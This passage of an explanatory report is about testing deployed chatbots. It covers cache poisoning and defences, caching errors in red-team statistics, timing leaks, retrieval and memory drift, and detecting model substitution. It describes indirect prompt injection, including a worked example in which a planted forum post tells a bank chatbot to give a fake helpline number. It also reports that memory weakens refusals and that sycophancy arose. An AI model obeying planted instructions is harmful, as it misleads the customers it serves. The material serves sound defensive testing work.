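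LaCache is weaker when the harmful part comes late. When the attacker asked for a correct answer first and malicious content second, 17.0% of attempts succeeded. In most of these cases, users would see a correct answer followed by something that often contradicted it, which might make them suspicious.

LaCache might also detect some outdated cached answers after a model is fixed. If the updated model refuses a question, its first 20 tokens should differ from those of the stored harmful answer. This would work only if the updated model generates the first 20 tokens, and Liang and colleagues did not test it.

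In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed a check on the stored question that needs much less computation. In the attacks they studied, the malicious stored question paraphrases an innocent one and adds something that changes the answer. Deleting the addition therefore makes the stored question more similar to the incoming one, an increase they call the deletion gain. Deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually makes it less similar.

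In one example, a user asks for the date of Samuel Blackwell's death, and the cache holds the question "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" with an answer that gives 1945. The similarity between the two questions is 0.974 with the year and 0.996 without it. This gain of 0.022 is well above the threshold of about 0.003, so the cache treats the entry as suspicious. It then checks whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, and rejects the entry because "1945" appears there. This second check keeps the cache from rejecting entries with harmless extra words. Deleting "Please tell me" from a question also increases the similarity, but those words don't affect the answer.

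Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared their method with several others on about 2,400 poisoned entries, with each method set to wrongly reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries each method blocked.

| Defence | Fluent questions with a wrong answer worked in | Questions with a wrong answer appended | Key collisions | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting text that a language model finds improbable | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 78.7 ms |
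| Adding a secret string to every question before embedding | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None |
| Asking a judge model | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion gain with the answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

The new method is fast because it does most of its computation when it stores an entry. Each entry needs 11 to 104 kilobytes of extra storage, and the check takes 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds, depending on the setup. Counting only attacks that would have delivered a poisoned answer, the success rates for the three kinds of attack, in the order of the table, fell from 30.0% to 0.6%, from 80.2% to 2.6% and from 91.6% to 1.4%. An attacker who knew the victim's exact question and optimised against the check still succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7%.

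LaCache does far worse in this table than in its own evaluation, probably because the attacks differ. Liang and colleagues mostly tested answers unlike the correct one, such as advertising or malicious instructions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues planted plausible wrong facts, and a wrong date of death can follow the same opening words as the right one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such cases. The choice therefore depends on whether a chatbot's operator is more worried about harmful content or subtle misinformation. Some caches compare only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker could evade the deletion method by putting the extra text in an earlier message, which wouldn't be checked.

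### Testing the cache by mistake

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and a red teamer sends the prompt 200 times. If the model writes a fresh answer each time, the probability that none is harmful is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

or about 0.0035%. With an exact-match cache, only the first request reaches the model, and the other 199 answers are copies. The tester has made one draw and will miss the attack with a probability of 95%.

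In the remaining 5% of cases, the first answer is harmful and the test records 200 successes out of 200. The measured rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and its standard error is about 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 fresh answers. A tester who doesn't know about the cache would also report far too much certainty. No successes in 200 attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

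The effective sample size is the number of times the model runs. If entries expire after an hour and the tester spreads the 200 requests over five hours, the model runs about five times, and the chance of missing the attack is still 77%.

A cache can also hide a change between two tests. The bank's March test sent 200 different prompts once each, so an exact-match cache would hardly have affected it. But if the cache kept answers for a month and the bank repeated the test after two weeks, the bank would get the same 200 answers, including the six harmful ones, even if the provider had replaced the model. The identical results would also suggest a noise floor of zero, which would make the next small difference look significant.

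A semantic cache can return a stored answer even when the prompt has been reworded. Attack prompts often place different harmful requests inside the same long role-play, so the prompts' embeddings may be very similar. If the chatbot refuses the first request, the cache could then return that refusal for many of the others, making the chatbot look safer than it is.

Testers with access to the gateway can avoid these errors. Cloudflare labels each response "HIT" or "MISS" and lets a request bypass the cache, so testers can count the fresh answers. Its default cache key includes the customer's credentials, so testers with separate credentials don't receive answers stored for ordinary customers. This lets them measure the model more accurately, but they may overlook a harmful cached answer that customers are getting. Outsiders can't see these labels, but long answers that match word for word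 at temperature 1 are a strong sign of a response cache.

### What prefix caches reveal through timing

Prefix caches don't affect the sample size, but they can leak information. A model starts answering sooner if the provider has already processed the opening of the prompt. An attacker who sends a guess and measures the delay may learn that someone else recently sent the same opening, and may be able to reconstruct a longer text from many guesses. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of this signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), most of the text that different users' prompts have in common is the application's standing instructions (the system prompt), so the main risk is that someone steals them. The paper also warns of a testing error much like the one with response caches.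 If requests that are meant to be uncached use the cache, they take as long as the cached ones and the system appears not to leak.

Providers limit the risk by separating customers' caches, and OpenAI does not share them between organisations. This can fail when an intermediary sends all its customers' requests under one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called them directly. Through the gateway OpenRouter, using OpenRouter's own credentials, one user's requests could match another's cached requests at all three providers. This happened for every such test request on Groq and for 4.8% on OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials. If the bank tested for leaks on the provider's own API and later moved to such a gateway, it would need to retest, even with the same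 snapshot.

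## Retrieved documents, stored memory and other changing inputs

Even when a chatbot runs the model afresh for every question, the model's input may have changed since the last test. Many chatbots add passages from a document store or the web to the user's question, and some also add notes about the user or descriptions of tools the model can call. This added text can change while the weights, system prompt and filters stay the same.

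### How retrieval selects passages

Answering from retrieved documents is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the bank's chatbot answers from the bank's help pages, it works roughly like this:

1. Software splits each page into passages, often one paragraph each.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, as in a semantic cache.
3. The software stores the vectors in the retrieval index.
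4. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
5. The software inserts the top few passages, say five, into the model's input along with the question.

Some systems rank passages by shared keywords instead, or combine both methods. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the process compactly. For a question $Q$, a document collection $\mathcal{D}$ and a similarity score $S$, the answer is

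$$\hat{A} = \text{LLM}\big(Q,\ \text{TopK}_{T \in \mathcal{D}}\, S(Q,T)\big).$$

Even with the same LLM, a chatbot's answer can change because someone edits the documents or replaces the embedding model used to search them. The change can be abrupt because the LLM receives only the five top-ranked passages, so a passage that drops from fifth to sixth place no longer affects the answer.

### Adding, editing and deleting documents

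Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how answers change when a document collection grows. A DeepSeek model answered 400 factual questions using the top eight documents from a collection of web pages, first with access to one of the collection's seven parts and then to all seven. The prompt and retrieval method stayed the same. The model answered each question twice with each collection, to show how often answers differed when nothing had changed. Pairs of answers disagreed 10.9% of the time when the collection was the same and 21.1% when it differed, so enlarging the collection added about 10 percentage points of disagreement.

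Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Of 800 comparisons, 46 stopped matching the reference answer and 34 started matching it. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model consistently gave one answer before the expansion and a different one afterwards. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the *Devastator* both times before the expansion and the *Executor* both times afterwards. The effect was much smaller, about 2 points, on a second set of 200 trivia questions, so these figures can't be carried over to other chatbots. But they support Ning and Li's view that rebuilding an index can amount to a "behavioral release", even when the model itself doesn't change.

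A chatbot may still retrieve the old version of an edited document if that version stays in the index. Suppose the bank extends a refund period from 30 to 60 days. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that both versions of such a policy have almost the same similarity to a customer's question, so the ranking doesn't show which one is current. In tests with the benchmark *HoH* (2025), retrieval returned outdated documents more than half the time.

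A document can also become outdated without any edit, because the facts change. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as treatments that doctors no longer recommend. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly without any documents, then showed it one outdated document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The second condition is closer to a typical company chatbot, whose system prompt often says to answer from the company's documents. However, a chatbot might do better if its index returned the current version alongside the old one. A model's behaviour can also depend on the date in its input, so testers should vary that date.

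Deleting a passage lets the next one in the ranking move up into the model's input. It may also remove the only passage that answers a question, though this was rare in one large reorganisation. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots of ten software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. The main repository, for a programming framework called LangChain, had lost 67% of its documents. Yet the 2025 collection still supported every key fact needed for 202 of 203 questions, because other repositories covered the same material. This result doesn't show that a chatbot would have given the same answers in both years.

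### Rebuilding the index

Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so a company that adopts a new embedding model has to recompute the whole index, and any ranking can change. In Kuissi and colleagues' results for the 2025 documents, an embedding model called Stella (1.5B) placed 37% of the relevant passages in its top 50, while GTE (large) placed 24%. Each model's figure changed by 0.3 percentage points between the two snapshots. On this measure, switching between those two models would have had a far larger effect than a year of changes to the documents.

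*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes how keeping the old embedding model also makes retrieval gradually worse as the documents and questions change.

### Web search

A chatbot that searches the web depends on an index that neither the bank nor its testers control. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared the results of identical queries run about two months apart. For ordinary Google-style search results, 45% of the links found in either run appeared in both. For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, the overlap was 18%. The topics covered stayed largely the same.

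Some of this is short-term variation rather than drift. In the same study, 9% to 27% of answers to yes-or-no questions, depending on the search engine, switched between "yes", "no" and "mixed" within five minutes. A tester who asks each question once in March and once in June will therefore see many changes that would also have appeared within one afternoon.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages of a website ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited over 90 days, to separate lasting patterns from noise. Within a two-week period, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Two weeks later, the share of variation still in common was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, it was 14%, 29% and zero. A finding about which sources a search chatbot relies on may therefore be badly out of date within a few months.

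### How documents affect refusals

Retrieved documents also affect whether a model answers harmful questions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers could all be found on Wikipedia. Each model was asked the questions once without documents and once with each of three sets of documents. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered accurately, so a higher figure means more harmful information reached the user.

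| Model | No documents | Page with the answer | Related pages without the answer | Random harmless pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With the same weights and questions, Llama's rate ranged from 0.3% to 41.3%. The low rates with random pages are weak evidence of safety, since a model may decline only because it can't find the answer in the documents. It may stop refusing if somebody later adds a page with the answer.

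Researchers disagree about whether harmless documents are also a risk. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without the top five passages from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% with them. Even when the retrieved passages were safe, the rate was 7.9%. The model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. But in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, a page containing the answer made all five models less safe, while related pages without the answer raised the rate for only two, and only slightly. The effect of harmless documents seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

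An and colleagues also found that attack prompts that worked on a model alone failed when the model was given retrieved documents, and that prompts tuned to particular documents could stop working if the system retrieved others. The bank therefore can't infer its chatbot's attack success rate from a test of the model alone, because the chatbot's rate could be higher or lower.

### A document planted after the test

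An attacker can exploit retrieval by publishing a document that the chatbot will later find. The document may contain false information, or it may contain instructions to the model, possibly hidden from human readers. Security researchers call the use of such instructions indirect prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that the attacker can plant the text long in advance, for instance in a product review or support ticket, and that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

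Suppose the bank's index includes a public customer forum. In March, a tester asks, "How do I report a card payment I don't recognise?" In May, an attacker posts a message on the forum with a hidden instruction for the model to give customers a fake helpline number. Nothing else in the index changes. The table shows the ranking for the tester's question, with invented similarity scores. Only the top five passages reach the model.

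| Rank | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting a payment (0.82) | Reporting a payment (0.82) |
| 2 | Disputing a payment (0.79) | Disputing a payment (0.79) |
| 3 | Freezing a card (0.76) | Freezing a card (0.76) |
| 4 | Refund times (0.73) | **Planted forum post (0.74)** |
| 5 | Fraud team opening hours (0.71) | Refund times (0.73) |
| 6 | Replacing a card (0.68) | Fraud team opening hours (0.71) |

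For a given question, the chance that the attack works is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

If the model obeys the hidden instruction 40% of the time when it receives the post, the success rate is 0 × 0.4 = 0 in March and 1 × 0.4 = 40% in June. More testing in March would not have revealed the June rate. A thousand attempts without a success give a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 0.4%, which is accurate for the March index but does not apply to June's.

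The March test result could have been zero even if the post had already been there. With a similarity of 0.70, the post would have ranked sixth, too low to be passed to the model. It would have moved into the top five as soon as the bank deleted its page on refund times, a change few people would expect to affect security.

A re-test can easily miss the post too. If only one of the bank's 200 attack prompts retrieves it, the number of successful attacks rises from six to seven at most, even though customers who ask about unrecognised payments get the fake number 40% of the time. Testers can measure the second factor in the formula without waiting for an attacker by planting their own document in a copy of the index.

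### How well planted documents work

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 document collections and found that text planted without regard to retrieval never reached the top five results for ordinary questions. When they tuned a few words of the text to resemble a target question, it almost always reached the top five. In one demonstration, a single planted email led a system of GPT-4o agents to leak secret login keys in about 80% of trials.

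Attackers may not need much tuning when the collection is small. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of about 5,200 and 3,600 scientific and medical documents. With a retriever that matched both keywords and meaning, one document repeating the whole question reached the top ten for 100% of questions in the first collection and 89% in the second. An attacker rarely knows a customer's exact wording, so the researchers also tested partial matches. For long questions, five planted documents containing four of the question's main words reached the top ten 89.5% of the time, compared with 39.5% for two words. These figures cover only the first factor in the formula, because the experiment didn't generate answers.

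Lu and colleagues measured both factors together by planting one document per question, written to look like a report that an accepted fact had changed. Across three sets of 100 questions and four models, 61% to 91% of answers adopted the false claim. *TRIS* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, the first systematic demonstration of this kind of attack, planted five documents per question to exceed 90%. But Lu and colleagues' collections held only about 115 to 9,100 genuine passages, compared with millions in the original datasets, so the planted documents faced little competition. The model that wrote the planted documents also usually judged whether the attack had worked.

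Evidence from live services avoids the problem of small collections. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept, confirmed that it did not already appear on the web, and published articles about it on ordinary public platforms. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services cited the articles, a change that a test run the day before publication would have missed. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited them on the first day, and ChatGPT took several days.

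The effect was weaker for other subjects. Three services cited the researchers' articles on an opinion topic that was already widely discussed. Over the week, 17.5% of 1,004 responses about the concept, an invented product and the opinion topic cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated distinctive content from them. The articles contained ordinary claims rather than hidden instructions, so the experiment shows how quickly planted text can reach a live chatbot, but not how often a model would follow instructions planted this way.

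The researchers deleted every article after the eleventh day, but Doubao still cited the ones about the invented concept on days 12 to 15. The bank's chatbot may also keep giving out the fake helpline number after the bank deletes the forum post, especially if its response cache has stored the number.

### User memory

Some chatbots save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. So when a red teamer with a new account asks the same question as a long-standing customer, the model receives a different input.

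Laboratory experiments have found that memory can affect safety. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) placed a preference for insecure code in the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. This raised the share of answers with vulnerable code by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 to 8.3 when the same text was in the user's prompt. A tester who pastes a user's stored memories into a prompt may therefore underestimate their effect. *PersistBench* (2026) used deliberately difficult cases and found that stored facts leaked into unrelated answers more than 40% of the time in most models tested. Most models also tended to defer to beliefs the user had expressed earlier.

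Memory can weaken refusals even if nobody plants anything in it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent whose refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% as it saved experience from earlier tasks, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory committed more safety violations than an agent without it when both handled the same ordinary emails. Because the emails changed over time, the researchers also saved the memory at several points and ran a fixed set of test prompts against each copy, which testers of other chatbots could also do.

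### Tool descriptions

A model that can call tools, for example to look up exchange rates, reads a short description of each tool. The tool's supplier often writes this description and can edit it after the bank has approved the tool. An edit could add an instruction to call the tool more often or to send it customer details, while the model's name and the bank's own instructions stay the same. The data the tool returns can also change.

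This argument is based on how tools work and, unlike the findings on planted documents and memory, has no measured success rate. It fits the broader case in *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) for evaluating the whole deployment, including its documents, memory and tools, instead of the model alone. The bank can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of each approved description and blocking any tool whose description changes.

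### Systems that learn from use

Documents, memories and tool descriptions change a chatbot's inputs but not its weights. A system that learns from its users would also change its weights, continuously and without a new version name. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such a system's refusals could weaken over time even if no one attacks it.

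The essay imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights according to which answers satisfy users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals with a good reason to ask. Many are telling the truth, so over thousands of conversations the assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it begins to refuse less often. A safety report from before its release would no longer describe it, and frequent re-testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests.

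This scenario is hypothetical. According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models as of January 2026. But related effects have occurred. The coding agent's memory weakened its refusals with no change to the weights, and user ratings seem to have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic through an ordinary update in April 2025. The essay's mechanism would change a model gradually, as in the first case, but by altering its weights, as in the second. The damage would also be harder to repair than a bad document or memory, which the bank can delete, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

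### Frozen or live data

Testers can freeze the documents or use whatever the live service retrieves. A frozen index makes results repeatable. Ning and Li retrieved the documents for every question twice, checked that both lists matched exactly and stored them before the model answered anything. Any disagreement between repeated answers then had to come from the model or the way the provider served it. If the bank keeps a copy of its March index, it can later restore the old documents to help find the cause of a change.

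But a frozen index from March will never contain a forum post from May. The attack in the worked example will score zero every time the bank repeats the test on its frozen copy, even while customers are calling the fake helpline. Only a test on live data can show what the service does now, though its result may be impossible to reproduce a few weeks later. If a chatbot uses a provider's web search, testers have little choice but to test on live data, because they can't freeze the provider's index. They can still save the pages behind each answer if the service shows them.

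The bank needs both kinds of test. The frozen copy is better for comparing March with June, but only tests of the live service can support claims about what customers receive. Saving the retrieved passages with every answer makes the live results much easier to interpret. The test questions may stay useful for longer than the documents. When Kuissi and colleagues reassessed which passages were relevant in 2025, their year-old questions ranked 14 retrieval models in nearly the same order as before on one of three measures, and in a broadly similar order on the other two.

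## Detecting from outside that a served model has changed

Suppose the bank saved several answers to each of a set of prompts in March. In June it can send the same prompts with the same settings and compare the new answers with the old ones. Individual answers will differ because of sampling and rounding, even if nobody has changed anything, so the bank has to test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer to a prompt is as probable in June as it was in March. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. If $P$ is the distribution in March and $Q$ is the distribution in June, the null hypothesis is $P = Q$, and the bank rejects it when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

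The prompts used to detect a change can be short and arbitrary because nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct or harmful. This makes the test cheap enough to run continuously, which is hard with a benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues, in their paper on log-probability tracking, mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

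### Comparing sampled texts

The oldest of these methods needs only the text of the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave models short excerpts from 25 Wikipedia articles and sampled about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. They counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token, because continuations at that temperature are rarely identical and counting exact repeats is of little use. This count is an example of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are.

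Let $k_{PP}$ be the average similarity between two March answers to the same prompt, $k_{QQ}$ the average between two June answers, and $k_{PQ}$ the average between a March answer and a June answer. The distance between the two months, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}.$$

If two answers from the same month agree at 20% of positions on average, but a March answer and a June answer agree at only 17%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06. If the system had not changed, a March answer and a June answer would also agree at about 20% of positions, and the distance would be close to zero. To get the p-value, the test shuffles answers between the two months many times and counts how often the resulting distance is at least 0.06.

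This test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models, although it was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training on computer code more than half of the time, even though all the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject evidently shifts a model's answers on others, so arbitrary prompts can reveal a change in the weights.

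In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine providers served Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights both at full precision and in a 16-bit version. Each test cost less than a dollar. On one set of prompts, answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. These results are more than two years old, and they compare hosts with a reference copy rather than with their own past answers. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they have to compare new answers with ones they saved earlier.

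### The log probabilities of a single token

Sampled text shows only the token drawn at each step, not the probabilities the model computed for the alternatives. Some APIs also return the logarithms of these probabilities, usually for the five to 20 most likely tokens. In log-probability tracking, the monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities returned with it.

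These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of batching and differences in hardware, so testers can't simply check whether they are equal. Chauvin and colleagues compare averages over several requests instead. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and the responses include $n$ different tokens, the test statistic is

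$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

If a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The table shows an invented example with two tokens and three requests a month.

| Request | "Hello", March | "The", March | "Hello", June | "The", June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.59 | −1.02 |
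| 2 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.61 | −0.98 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.15. A permutation test pools the six requests and divides them into two groups of three in every possible way. Of the 20 divisions, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped give an $S$ as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three requests a month, the p-value can't be lower than this, however large the change. With ten a month, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00001.

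In this example the probability of "Hello" falls from about 61% to 55%. A tester who saw only the sampled tokens would need more than a thousand answers from each month to detect that shift reliably.

### Prompts with two tied tokens

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 of those endpoints (23%) returned them. In a later paper, Chauvin and colleagues present border-input tracking (B3IT), which achieves similar sensitivity from text alone by using carefully chosen prompts.

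A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small update to the model raises the score of one of them by 0.01. The effect depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Chance of drawing the raised token before the update | Chance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
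| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

If two tokens have equal scores, an update that slightly raises one of them makes the software pick that token almost every time at a very low temperature. If one token already leads by 2, the software picks it almost every time at temperature 0.1, and the same update has no visible effect.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens, their formula reduces to

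$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token, $T$ is the temperature and $\delta$ is the small change in the gap between the two scores. The higher this value, the fewer answers the tester needs. At a tie, $p(1-p)$ equals ¼ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without bound as $T$ approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio goes to zero.

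Many prompts behave as if they had an exact tie, even though ties should almost never occur in theory, because computers round the scores and batching makes them fluctuate. To find these prompts, the monitoring software sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of the kept prompts 50 times as a reference.

To check later whether the model has changed, the software sends five border inputs three times each. If the model is unchanged and two answers are equally likely, a prompt still gets three identical answers a quarter of the time, so that result from a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability that all five prompts get three identical answers by chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another, so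 the software may have to search for new ones after a change.

### How small a change the tests can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to compare detection methods on changes they had made themselves. It makes 58 altered copies of an open model by training it on a few more conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The log-probability study used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

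The researchers rated each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher score when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
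| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark, MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is far cheaper. The costs are for one answer per prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, it takes ten hours to collect the ten new answers used in each comparison.

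Model equality testing does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments because many of the changes are much smaller than quantization. When the change was deleting weights, it reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half of them were gone. The algebra questions reached the same AUC with a sixteenth of the weights deleted, and log-probability tracking with a thousandth or less. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training on one conversation. All three methods struggled with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a form of training that alters the model much less.

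The border-input study used nine models and a wider range of changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61 for the same amount and 0.88 for $67 a year.

An important limitation of TinyChange for red teaming is that it only includes changes to the weights, so it can't measure how well any of these methods detects a new filter or routing rule.

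### Estimating the share of redirected requests

A change may affect only some requests, for example when a gateway secretly sends part of its traffic to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a method called IRIS that estimates how large this part is. If a share $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to a substitute with distribution $R$, the customer receives the mixture

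$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R.$$

IRIS asks the model for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits, such as favouring certain digits. A classifier learns these habits from samples of known models. It then marks a response as a "tell" if it is untypical of the model the gateway claims to serve. If $t_P$ is the share of tells among genuine responses, $t_R$ the share among the substitute's responses and $t$ the share that the tester observes, the estimate is

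$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{t - t_P}{t_R - t_P}.$$

With 5% tells from the genuine model, 65% from the substitute and 23% from the gateway, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing real responses from 17 models to imitate a dishonest gateway. They tried all 272 pairings of claimed model and substitute. In 218 of these, the two models responded in clearly different ways. For those pairings, when 30% of requests went to the substitute, IRIS detected it with 80 queries 85% of the time on average, and it raised a false alarm in 1.7% of honest cases. Its estimates of the substituted share were off by about four percentage points. Without samples of the substitute, IRIS still detected the mixing 78% of the time but could give only a lower limit for the share. The other 54 pairings involved closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models, or a claimed model without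 distinctive response patterns.

The smaller the share of requests that go to a different model, the more queries it takes to detect the change. When the two models produced clearly different outputs, the median was about 8 queries for a 40% share and 64 for a 5% share. Halving the share therefore roughly doubled the number of queries, whereas with similar models it quadruples the number. If the doubling continued below 5%, detecting the 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025 would have taken about 400 queries. It would probably have taken many more, because those requests reached the same model on differently configured servers.

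Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested a similar method on 16 recent models. Their audit sends five prompts 50 times each, asking the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. It then compares the frequency of each choice against a stored reference. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four models they examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct when the endpoint served either the claimed model or one of the other 15.

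In the same experiment, Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered the system prompt or the settings, then ran the audit again. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the audit still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time, but some of these changes made it frequently reject the other three models. Moderate changes, such as requiring a particular answer format, made it reject DeepSeek Flash 99% to 100% of the time. Yet it never detected some of the large changes to Claude and DeepSeek. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the provider has substituted another model, although it may be useful to a bank that wants to know about any change.

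### Changes found in live services

A monitor that runs hourly makes 8,760 comparisons a year, so at a significance level of 0.05 it would raise about 438 false alarms even if the endpoint never changed. Long-term monitoring therefore needs a stricter rule for raising alarms or a method designed for repeated testing. For example, *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) 使用 confidence sets that remain valid under continuous monitoring and tests them in a partly simulated audit of model routing.

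Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
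|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
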